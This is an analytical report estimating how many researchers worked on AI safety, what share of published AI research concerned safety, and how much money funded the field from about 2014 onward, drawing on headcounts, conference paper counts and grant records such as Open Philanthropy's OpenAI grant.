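| Research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger | 2016 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15 |
| "Alignment Forum" | 2018 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 50 |
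| Ten groups that began in 2020 or later | 2020–2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Total | | 25 | 54 | 107 | 237 |

The model's total for 2016 is about twice Farquhar's sum. It puts eight safety researchers at DeepMind, while Farquhar, writing at the time, reported three or four, most of them new. The model assumes that safety staff grew in a straight line from the company's founding, but DeepMind existed for years before it hired anyone for safety. The model also puts 10.9 researchers at MIRI, which had seven research fellows, and none at OpenAI, which probably had one or so.

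A straight line also overstates the early size of any group that grew faster as it got bigger. If OpenAI had one safety researcher in 2016 and the number grew by the same percentage every year to reach 20 in 2022, it would have had about seven in 2020, roughly half the model's figure. The field as a whole probably grew this way, since McAleese's own later data show slow growth up to about 2020 and rapid growth afterwards.

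For 2018, the model's estimate of 54 is close to both the spreadsheet and the Vox figure. Some of this agreement is luck, because the model probably includes too many people at MIRI and FHI and includes no independent researchers, whose row starts from zero that year.

The "Alignment Forum" row is the main problem with the 2020 count. McAleese used it for people who posted on the forum and did not work at any of the listed organisations, but his first version included some who did. A reader checked eight of the leading posters of 2022 and found that four or five were already counted under organisations such as MIRI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center. McAleese then checked the posters one by one and replaced the row in his main table with 80 "other" researchers, which raised his total for 2022. He did not update the growth table. The figure of 80 is little help for 2020, because it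 includes participants in training programmes that began in 2021 or later.

Without the forum row, the 2020 total falls from 107 to 82. McAleese also lowered his 2022 figures for CHAI from 30 to 25 and for MIRI from 15 to 10 after readers objected, and those changes reduce the 2020 total to 74. Some independent researchers should be added back, though probably fewer than the 25 removed with the forum row. The total is then consistent with a 2021 presentation that put the number of people working full-time on technical alignment at fewer than 100.

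The model's growth rate is less reliable than its totals. In the model, the field doubles every two years between 2016 and 2020, but much of that growth results from the starting dates. Four research groups that begin at zero in 2016 account for more than three-quarters of the increase up to 2018, and the forum row accounts for nearly half of the increase after that.

### Estimates for each year

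Non-technical researchers are harder to count, because policy institutes usually work on many subjects and few of their staff focus mainly on existential risk. McAleese estimated the number at 86 in 2022, with a range of 41 to 203. A reader thought about 55 was more accurate, partly because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where McAleese counted ten researchers, is a national security think tank with a broader purpose. The website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which McAleese also included, listed many advisers and affiliates for AI but only about three research staff.

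For these organisations, the straight-line formula gives about 10 non-technical researchers in 2016, 20 in 2018 and 45 in 2020, using McAleese's 2022 sizes and the founding dates from a list he made later. The 2016 figure is too low because the list omits FHI's strategy researchers and includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, only from 2018. FHI had 16 staff of all kinds in 2015, according to Wiblin, so the omission could amount to several people. But the formula also gives DeepMind five policy researchers in 2016, which is probably too many.

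The ranges in the next table are judgements based on all these sources. They are in full-time equivalents (FTE) at the end of each year and exclude support staff and adjacent work.

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Main evidence for the technical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15–30 | 10–25 | Farquhar's staff figures, plus an allowance for FHI and universities |
| 2017 | 25–45 | 15–30 | Todd's 30; the model's 39; Wiblin's limit of 100 for both kinds together |
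| 2018 | 45–65 | 20–40 | The September spreadsheet; Vox's 50; the model's 54 |
| 2019 | 50–85 | 25–50 | Larks's 110 authors, less occasional co-authors; the model's 68 without the forum row |
| 2020 | 60–100 | 30–65 | The model's 74 to 107; Leech's 37 as a minimum; the 2021 limit of 100 |

The 2018 figures are the most reliable, because a list of individuals, a published estimate and the model all give about the same number. The 2019 and 2020 figures depend more on the model. The ranges for neighbouring years overlap, so it is unclear how fast the field grew in any one year. But the ranges for 2016 and 2020 do not overlap, and even on the lowest estimate of growth, the technical field doubled in those four years. The non-technical figures are less reliable in every year, and counting policy work more strictly could halve them.

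Broader definitions give larger numbers for the same period. About 450 of the roughly 2,000 people highly engaged in effective altruism in 2021 were working on AI safety. That is several times the number of researchers in the table, and it presumably includes people who worked in support roles, ran programmes or spent only part of their time on the subject.

### Counts since 2020

Hilton's estimate for 2022 was about 400 people, three-quarters of them technical. He made three separate estimates and took their geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together:

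| Source of the estimate | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| Leech's method | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's count | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The highest technical figure comes from Leech's method, which, unlike the others, allows for academics outside the safety community whose research is relevant. Hilton reduced that allowance to fit his own narrower definition, but the estimate was still two to three times as high as the others. The three estimates are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same organisations.

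80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 within a matter of weeks. Hilton stressed that the increase reflected a better estimate and not a notable change in the number of researchers. He had spent three or four hours on the earlier figure and about two days on the new one.

McAleese counted again in 2025 and found about 600 FTE in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. His first model had predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, about 22% fewer than the 620 at active organisations on the new list. The new list also has flaws, such as including Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

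A researcher at CHAI made a more basic objection: McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out many people who do safety research at universities or companies that do not use the label. Some employees of the listed organisations do other work, but the critic expected the omissions to outweigh this. He said that CHAI had about 18 technical FTE, not the ten McAleese listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had used the staff of such organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. The policy count also included overestimates. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge 25 people, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

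The 2025 list is also broader than the earlier ones, so comparing it with 2020 is risky. It includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTE and a founding date of 2018. In 2020, Leech had used the centre as his example of academic work outside the safety community, because it studied many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. The older rule would have classed its researchers as adjacent instead of including them in the total.

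80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* said in 2026 that "only a few thousand" people were focused on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include the misuse of AI to seize power as well as the loss of control over AI systems, so part of the increase since Wiblin's "fewer than 100" comes from a wider definition of the problem.

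## What share of published AI research concerned safety

From 2018 to 2020, somewhere between 0.3% and 2% of published AI research was about safety. The low figure comes from three leading machine-learning conferences and a narrow definition of safety, and the high one from a very large collection of English-language articles and a broad definition. The share of researchers working on safety may have been different, since one researcher may publish six papers in a year and another none.

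### How a count of papers works

Researchers can estimate the share of AI papers that concern safety by choosing a set of papers, defining what counts as safety, sorting the papers by that definition, and dividing the number of safety papers by the total.

Researchers can calculate the share of AI papers about safety from a whole database or only from the papers that certain conferences accepted. Leading conferences carry about as much weight in computer science as good journals do, so Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 106,622 conference papers for their study of AI's branches, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. A conference also publishes a complete list of the papers it accepted, so the total to divide by is known.

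Sorting papers by topic is harder, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and includes unrelated papers that use the same ones, such as those where "alignment" means lining up two images. Another method groups papers by citation links. According to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, this can find work that lacks the expected terms, but the groups do not neatly match topics. The most recent counts use a language model to sort papers by title and abstract.

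Sorting errors matter most when safety papers are rare. Suppose 26 of 3,669 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds all 26 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Those 36 extra papers raise the measured share from 0.7% to 1.7%. If the true share were 8%, the same error rate would raise the measured share only to about 9%.

### Growth since 2015

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made one of the earlier counts of safety papers. In January 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019, with separate searches for topics such as fairness, adversarial examples and reward hacking. They adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

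The number of AI safety publications rose markedly after 2015, and work on interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the rise. Very little work on AI policy appeared before 2018. There were also few papers on reward hacking or interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system while it runs).

It is less clear what kind of research was growing. The interpretability search matched any record containing "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability". *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers in the results, 249, and common keywords included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Much of this was probably applied work on models that people can read, with little connection to MIRI or FHI. Papers that mentioned both AI and existential risk appeared in the ethics search.

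Juric and colleagues gave no total for AI research, so their count shows that safety papers increased but not what share of AI research they made up. Some of the increase may reflect the growth of AI publishing, and they list the rising number of journals and conferences as a possible bias. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found more papers each year from 2016 in their review, but they had no total for comparison either.

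### About 2% of a very large literature

ETO estimated in two analyses that safety made up about 2% of AI research. The first found about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over that period. The second found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. There were therefore 4.12 times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018, an average increase of about 33% a year. Safety was still a small part of the total because the rest of AI research was growing too.

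The 2% is an average over six years, and more of the articles come from the later years. If growth was steady, over half of the 30,000 articles in the first analysis appeared in 2021 and 2022, and the two analyses together imply between 5,000 and 6,000 safety articles in 2020. These yearly figures are rough because actual growth was less even, with an especially large jump in 2023. The share for 2018 to 2020 may have been somewhat below 2%.

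The way ETO trained its classifier also casts some doubt on the growth rate. ETO wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. The classifier learned from the labels these rules gave to a large set of articles, rather than directly from the much smaller set that staff had marked by hand. Most of the rules presumably relied on keywords, but ETO says it also used publication year. If a recent date made an article more likely to get a safety label, the classifier could exaggerate growth.

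Comparing successive editions of the data is also unreliable. Americans contributed to 40% of the safety articles in the first analysis and 30% in the second. In the latest edition, ETO's *AI safety*, the United States has 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Moving the period forward by two years is unlikely to have halved the American share. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which could explain part of the drop.

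### Counts at the leading conferences

A public tracker released in 2026 covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main general conferences in machine learning. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted there from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: the safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Safety accounted for 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 and 26 of 3,669 in 2020. Its share first passed 1% in 2023 and reached 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

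*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) used a wider set of ten conferences. Four cover machine learning and AI (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Safety in this count means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Silva chose this narrow definition because leading AI companies use much the same one to decide which risks require action.

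A language model screened 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept any that might be about safety or ethics. A second version of the model then read the candidates and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share | Safety papers at the ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
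| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two counts agree closely but are not independent. Both cover three of the same conferences, sort papers into nearly the same four classes, and use language models from DeepSeek.

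The early figures are also fragile because the numbers are so small. If the tracker's model had misjudged five more abstracts in 2019, the share could have been 0.5% instead of 0.3%. Silva tested the ten-conference count by running a sample through another company's model. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep at the screening stage, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim. Because most candidates pass that second check, two models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

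κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Silva reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. That is only a moderate result, though when one of the two authors reviewed 34 of these disagreements, the original model's answer was right in 29. The count of 34 papers for 2020 could easily be wrong by several, but errors of this kind could not produce the rise to 1,282.

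### Safety compared with ethics

In 2020 the ten conferences accepted 318 papers on AI ethics, more than nine times as many as on safety. Both subjects then grew, but safety grew much faster and was slightly ahead by 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics made up roughly 5% to 7% of all accepted papers throughout.

Silva found that 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. Automated metrics, such as scores on a standard test, were part of the evidence in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, while 78% of ethics abstracts did.

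Silva mainly argues that the rise of AI safety has drawn attention away from harms to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly due to the definitions, which class most research on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. Silva acknowledges this and also examined the wording of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

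### Why the estimates run from 0.3% to 2%

A 2020 paper on adversarial training for image classifiers would count as safety research under ETO's definition, which covers adversarial examples and noisy or corrupted data. Silva, who counts robustness as safety only for large language models and AI agents, would put it under reliability. The tracker's safety class included some work on adversarial robustness, its largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but similar papers could also go into its reliability class.

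Robustness was already a busy subject by 2020, so this rule affects many papers. Of the 34 safety papers Silva counted for that year, about 19 dealt with interpretability or understanding how models work, and about six with the theory of intelligent agents. Even this narrow count can include work that wasn't motivated by existential risk, because it covers interpretability research that explains how models reason in general, whatever the researcher's purpose.

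The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva matched papers from the ten conferences with those that Roytburg and Miller had classified using a broader definition of safety. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's screening model classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81% of papers.

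Yet their overall shares are almost the same, even though they counted mostly different papers. Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 papers with only safety keywords make up 2.8% of their collection for 2020 to 2025, and Silva's 2,182 make up 3.1%. This is largely a coincidence, because Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly but did not have the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, when safety research was most common.

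ETO's definition is broad, but it leaves out some work that narrower definitions include. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, and public-policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set much of the field's technical agenda, might not be counted.

The share also depends on which papers are included in the total. ETO's total covers many kinds of AI articles, including applied work that would never appear at NeurIPS, so adding or removing robustness papers cannot convert its 2% into a conference share. For research on the safety of advanced AI, the conference figures of 0.3% to 0.7% are the closest available for 2019 and 2020. Neither conference count covers 2016 to 2018.

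### What conference counts miss

Many people in the field posted on the Alignment Forum, published reports through their own institutes, or released preprints (papers made public before peer review) instead of writing for conferences. Silva's count also leaves out workshop papers, because it covers only each conference's main programme.

Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to record AI safety research in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They asked safety organisations for lists of their work and searched the references of review articles. They included journal articles, conference papers, reports, preprints and books if concern about transformative AI had motivated the work, and left out anything that would probably have been written without that concern.

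Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, while the tracker listed 9 and 26. The definitions differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of the safety papers missing from the conferences, but Riedel and Deibel's database is much larger even though it excludes most research on adversarial examples. With web posts included, they had 125 technical items for 2019 and 161 for 2020, but their coverage of posts was haphazard, and a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper.

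The database also has gaps. A robustness researcher pointed out that it included the paper AugMix but omitted another on how corrupted images affect classifiers, although both had the same first author and came out in the same year. AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the organisations that Riedel and Deibel tracked. The researcher worried that judging papers by motive would in practice mean judging them by employer, which would disadvantage junior academics. Riedel and Deibel's side replied that the solution was to remove most of DeepMind's robustness papers too.

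Papers from the safety organisations alone fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel could not explain why. They suggested that the pandemic might have reduced output, researchers might have moved to blog posts, or organisations might not yet have reported their latest work. If the last explanation is right, the fall is at least partly due to counting in December 2020. No count could include the work that MIRI kept private.

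Later counts have not solved the problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers and added some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as safety papers. This method can find preprints that no conference accepted, but it still under-represents blog posts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are not peer-reviewed, many later appear as conference papers, and there seemed to be no practical way to search them all without distorting the study's network of authors.

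Conference figures probably understate safety's share of AI research. Leaving out other work makes that share too low only if safety researchers were more likely than other AI researchers to publish outside conferences. Other AI researchers also released many preprints and reports, but forum posts were a far more important outlet for people working on AI risk than for most machine learning researchers.

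### Who was behind the safety papers

In 2019, five of the tracker's nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available were, or 16%. The tracker's makers found these links by searching each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for names from a list of organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each mention was a real affiliation or thanks for support.

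The 2019 percentage means little on its own, because a single paper changes it by 11 points. The 2026 figure is a minimum, since the search misses organisations not on the list and credits deep in an appendix. Even so, the change is too large for a few missed credits to explain. The number of papers with known backing rose from 5 to 150, while the number without it rose from 4 to 804. Most of the growth at these conferences therefore came from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that made up the field in 2019.

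## How much was spent on AI safety and who paid

In 2014 the whole AI safety field spent less than $2 million. By 2020 it probably spent between $20 million and $50 million a year, and most of the donated money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The range is wide because some estimates include company researchers and others only donations, and because people assign the same money to different years. Estimates also depend heavily on whether they count the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. That grant was three-quarters of everything the foundation gave for AI risk that year, but it is debatable whether it was safety money.

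### Money committed, granted and spent

A donor commits money by promising it to a cause and grants it by awarding it to a particular recipient. The recipient may then take years to spend it. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) describes a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. A total based on award dates includes all $3.75 million in 2017, while a total based on spending includes about $1.25 million in each of the three years, if MIRI used the money evenly.

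Open Philanthropy's annual reviews use an even earlier date. *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* counts a grant as "recommended" once an investigator has proposed it and Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna have approved it. The formal agreement and the checks on the recipient usually came later and, at that time, often took months. Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of the foundation's money.

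Grants can come years after the pledge that funds them. Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in January 2015, and FLI was still distributing it in the summer of 2018.

### Farquhar's estimates for 2014 to 2017

In his budget survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Farquhar tried to count money when the work took place and not when a funder announced it. His figures, in millions of dollars, show spending roughly doubling in 2015 and again in 2016:

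| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | – |
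| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The company figures are the least reliable. Farquhar had no accounts from the laboratories, so he asked people inside and outside them how much time individual researchers spent on safety. He then assumed that a full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, his estimate of $1.60 million for 2016 would cover 5.3 full-time researchers. His staff figures imply between 3.5 and 7 company researchers at the end of 2016, and fewer earlier in the year, so 5.3 seems high as an average. However, the assumed cost per researcher could be too low. If it were $600,000, the same staff would have cost $3.2 million and the field's total for 2016 would have been about $8.2 million.

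Higher pay also accounted for some of the growth. By Farquhar's figures, a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much, so such moves raised the field's spending without adding researchers.

For FLI's grants, he assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. FLI awarded roughly $7 million, so he estimated that recipients spent $2.6 million in 2016, about two-fifths of his total for that year. If universities had hired more slowly, some of the apparent growth in 2016 would have occurred in 2017.

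Farquhar's survey contains two inconsistencies. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table has them growing by 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. He also gave two forecasts for 2017: $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million above a pie chart, which also appears in the copy that AI Impacts published on 20 February 2017. In the pie chart he assumed that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, would spend $1 million, but he left that item blank in the table. This explains most of the $1.41 million difference. The lower forecast is better for comparison with 2016 because his total for that year included almost nothing for rationality training.

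His totals would be much higher under a broader definition of safety. He left out near-term AI policy, and he mentioned only in passing that the MIT Media Lab had announced a $27 million centre whose plans were still unclear. That sum was four times his total for the whole field in 2016.

### The Future of Life Institute's two grant rounds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its first round of grants in 2015, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The largest award was $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a strategy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Other teams studied how machines could learn people's preferences, who should be liable for harm done by autonomous systems, and how AI would affect jobs. Not all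 of this would count as safety work under a test based on existential risk.

It is also unclear how much of the research was new. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that they thought eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway, and that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would also have happened without the money. They had become more worried about academics relabelling existing research as safety research to win grants. But they rated four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow and found nine others promising enough that they might have funded them directly. Recipients reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, though many of the projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate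 student to cost.

The second round, in 2018, was smaller and focused on artificial general intelligence. Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million. FLI gave out $2 million, less than a twentieth of that. The ten grants that Conn (2018) lists in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* range from $78,289, for a guide to utility functions, to $276,000 each for Allan Dafoe's research on AI governance and Marcus Hutter's on the control of idealised AI systems. Many researchers wanted the money, but some may have been relabelling other work, so the total requested does not show how much good safety research went unfunded.

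Both rounds drew on Musk's original $10 million pledge. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution, they used about $7.8 million of it. Counting the full pledge in 2015 would have overstated how much the field received from these rounds.

### Open Philanthropy and the smaller funds

The grant to FLI was Open Philanthropy's first large grant for AI safety. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) dates the award to August 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's recommended grants for all causes rose from under $20 million to over $100 million, and its AI grants that year included $500,000 for MIRI.

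The foundation's own figure for 2017 is much larger. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put the foundation's recommendations on AI risk at about $40 million, including $30 million for OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to three technical research grants, for MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, with more than half of it going to MIRI. About $3.5 million was left for everything else.

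Open Philanthropy's grants varied a great deal from year to year because it often paid for several years of work at once. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases updated in January 2025, cites an $11 million grant to CHAI that covered five years. The foundation's PhD fellowships were smaller, and the 2020 class cost $2.3 million. A search of its AI grants misses some relevant money. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists $626,000 in general support for FLI between 2017 and 2020 under global catastrophic risks.

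Other funders gave much less:

- *The Long-Term Future Fund*, which makes small grants for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, began in 2017. "An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation" attributes about $10 million of its grants to AI safety, including some $4.3 million in 2023. Its AI grants from 2017 to 2022 therefore came to less than $6 million, an average of under $1 million a year.
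- *The Survival and Flourishing Fund* began making grants in 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Its AI safety grants reached about $53 million, but $30 million of that was in 2023, which leaves at most $23 million for its first four years.
- *The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a charity that supports work on existential risk, was among the largest donors to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser. MIRI (2018) raised $2.5 million from 341 donors in that campaign, including the cryptocurrency inventor Vitalik Buterin and several professional poker players.

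MIRI's fundraiser alone brought in more than the $2.08 million that Farquhar had forecast for all technical research at non-profits in 2017. MIRI did not have to spend the money that year, but his forecast may still have been too low.

Adding these funds together can count the same money twice, because they also give to one another. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

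### The $40 million estimate for 2019

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors in effective altruism gave $40 million to work on AI risk in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. This is the most detailed estimate of donations near the end of the period.

Despite its date, this figure is mostly an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, which 80,000 Hours used to smooth out large multi-year awards, with small adjustments. 80,000 Hours then guessed that other donors gave a total of $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the effective altruism movement, and divided this among the causes based on its impressions. It called all the results "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved.

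The estimate implies a rough figure for Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2018 and 2019. AI, biosecurity, movement building and the other long-term causes received about $120 million in total, of which a guessed $30 million, or a quarter, came from other donors. If other donors also provided a quarter of AI funding, Open Philanthropy gave AI an average of $30 million a year, or $90 million over the three years. It gave $40 million in 2017, which leaves about $50 million for 2018 and 2019 together. If other donors gave almost nothing to AI, the figure for those two years rises to about $80 million.

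The increase from Farquhar's $6.56 million for 2016 to 80,000 Hours' $40 million for 2019 is partly due to a difference in method. Farquhar counted spending and included company researchers, while 80,000 Hours counted grants and left out companies, as well as donors who did not give in the name of effective altruism.

The excluded donors also gave large sums to AI. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported in 2019 that donations for AI of all kinds had reached about $583 million since 2015. Much of that went to universities for general AI research, but some paid for studies of AI's possible harms.

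### Was the OpenAI grant safety money?

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could use as it wished. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this broader arrangement.

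Open Philanthropy acknowledged on the grant page that its money would support an organisation that then worked mostly on advancing the state of the art. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. It believed that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on risk. It thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory could help it increase safety work there and make such work more respectable elsewhere. It also thought the future was too hard to predict to stake as much on any one line of research as on the partnership.

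The grant counts as safety spending if judged by the funder's motive, but mostly does not if judged by the work it funded. At Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 a year per researcher, $10 million a year would have paid for 33 safety researchers, when the entire field had perhaps 25 to 45 technical researchers in 2017. OpenAI had far fewer than 33. Even McAleese's straight-line model, which is probably an overestimate, gives it about 3 in 2017, 7 in 2018 and 10 in 2019. Together they would have cost about $6 million over the three years, a fifth of the grant.

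The effect of the grant is harder to judge, because it depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. The commenter thought it would probably have had to raise money sooner or would have received more from its other backers. The commenter also said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, although it was hard to prove what difference this made.

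Another participant replied that extra money buys extra attempts at a breakthrough, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw and with perhaps a 1% chance of a winning ball. If OpenAI could already afford n draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one win by

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰).

This is about 26 percentage points if n is 0, about 10 if n is 100, and almost nothing if n is 1,000. The numbers were only an illustration, but they show that the answer depends on how much other money OpenAI could count on. Its founding donors had spoken of up to $1 billion. If that money was available, the grant did little to speed up OpenAI's research, but OpenAI also had little financial need to listen to Open Philanthropy.

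The grant changes every total for these years:

| Measure | Without the OpenAI grant | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending forecast for 2017 (Farquhar), with or without one year's payment | $9.1 million | $19.1 million |
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2017, by award date | about $10 million | about $40 million |
| Donations in 2019 (80,000 Hours) | about $30 million | about $40 million |

The last row is correct only if the three-year average includes the whole grant. The lower figures are better for measuring safety research and comparing it with capabilities work, because most of the grant paid for capabilities work. The higher figures show how much donors gave in the hope of reducing AI risk.

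By 2020 the three years of payments had ended or nearly ended. "An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation" quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year. Headcounts provide a rough check. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow including support staff and other costs. With 90 to 165 researchers of all kinds in 2020, at $250,000 to $300,000 each, the field would have spent about $22 million to $50 million, which fits the upper part of Ord's range. For 2016, 25 to 55 researchers at $250,000 each would have cost $6 million to $14 million. Farquhar's figure of $6.56 million is near the bottom of that range, perhaps because some of those people were students or unpaid.

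### Dependence on one funder

In 2016 the field still had several sources of money. Companies paid for about a quarter of the spending that Farquhar counted, FLI's grants paid for most of the academic work, and MIRI had its own donors. Open Philanthropy became dominant in the following years. By the estimate above, it provided about three-quarters of the donations for AI and related causes between 2017 and 2019. "An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation" lists totals up to 2024 of about $336 million for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $32 million from the short-lived FTX Future Fund and $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's share of the four funds' total is similar, at 78%, though these figures leave out company spending and most individual donors.

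A foundation with that large a share can influence which research happens, and a few people made Open Philanthropy's decisions. It had designed its process to give key individuals, including its leader, Holden Karnofsky, "major weight" in choosing causes and grants. Its small circle of technical advisors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the page announcing its grant to OpenAI.

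The advisers' views affected who received money. Open Philanthropy provided only about a sixth of the money for FLI's first round of grants, but Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy believed none of the ten would have advanced without him.

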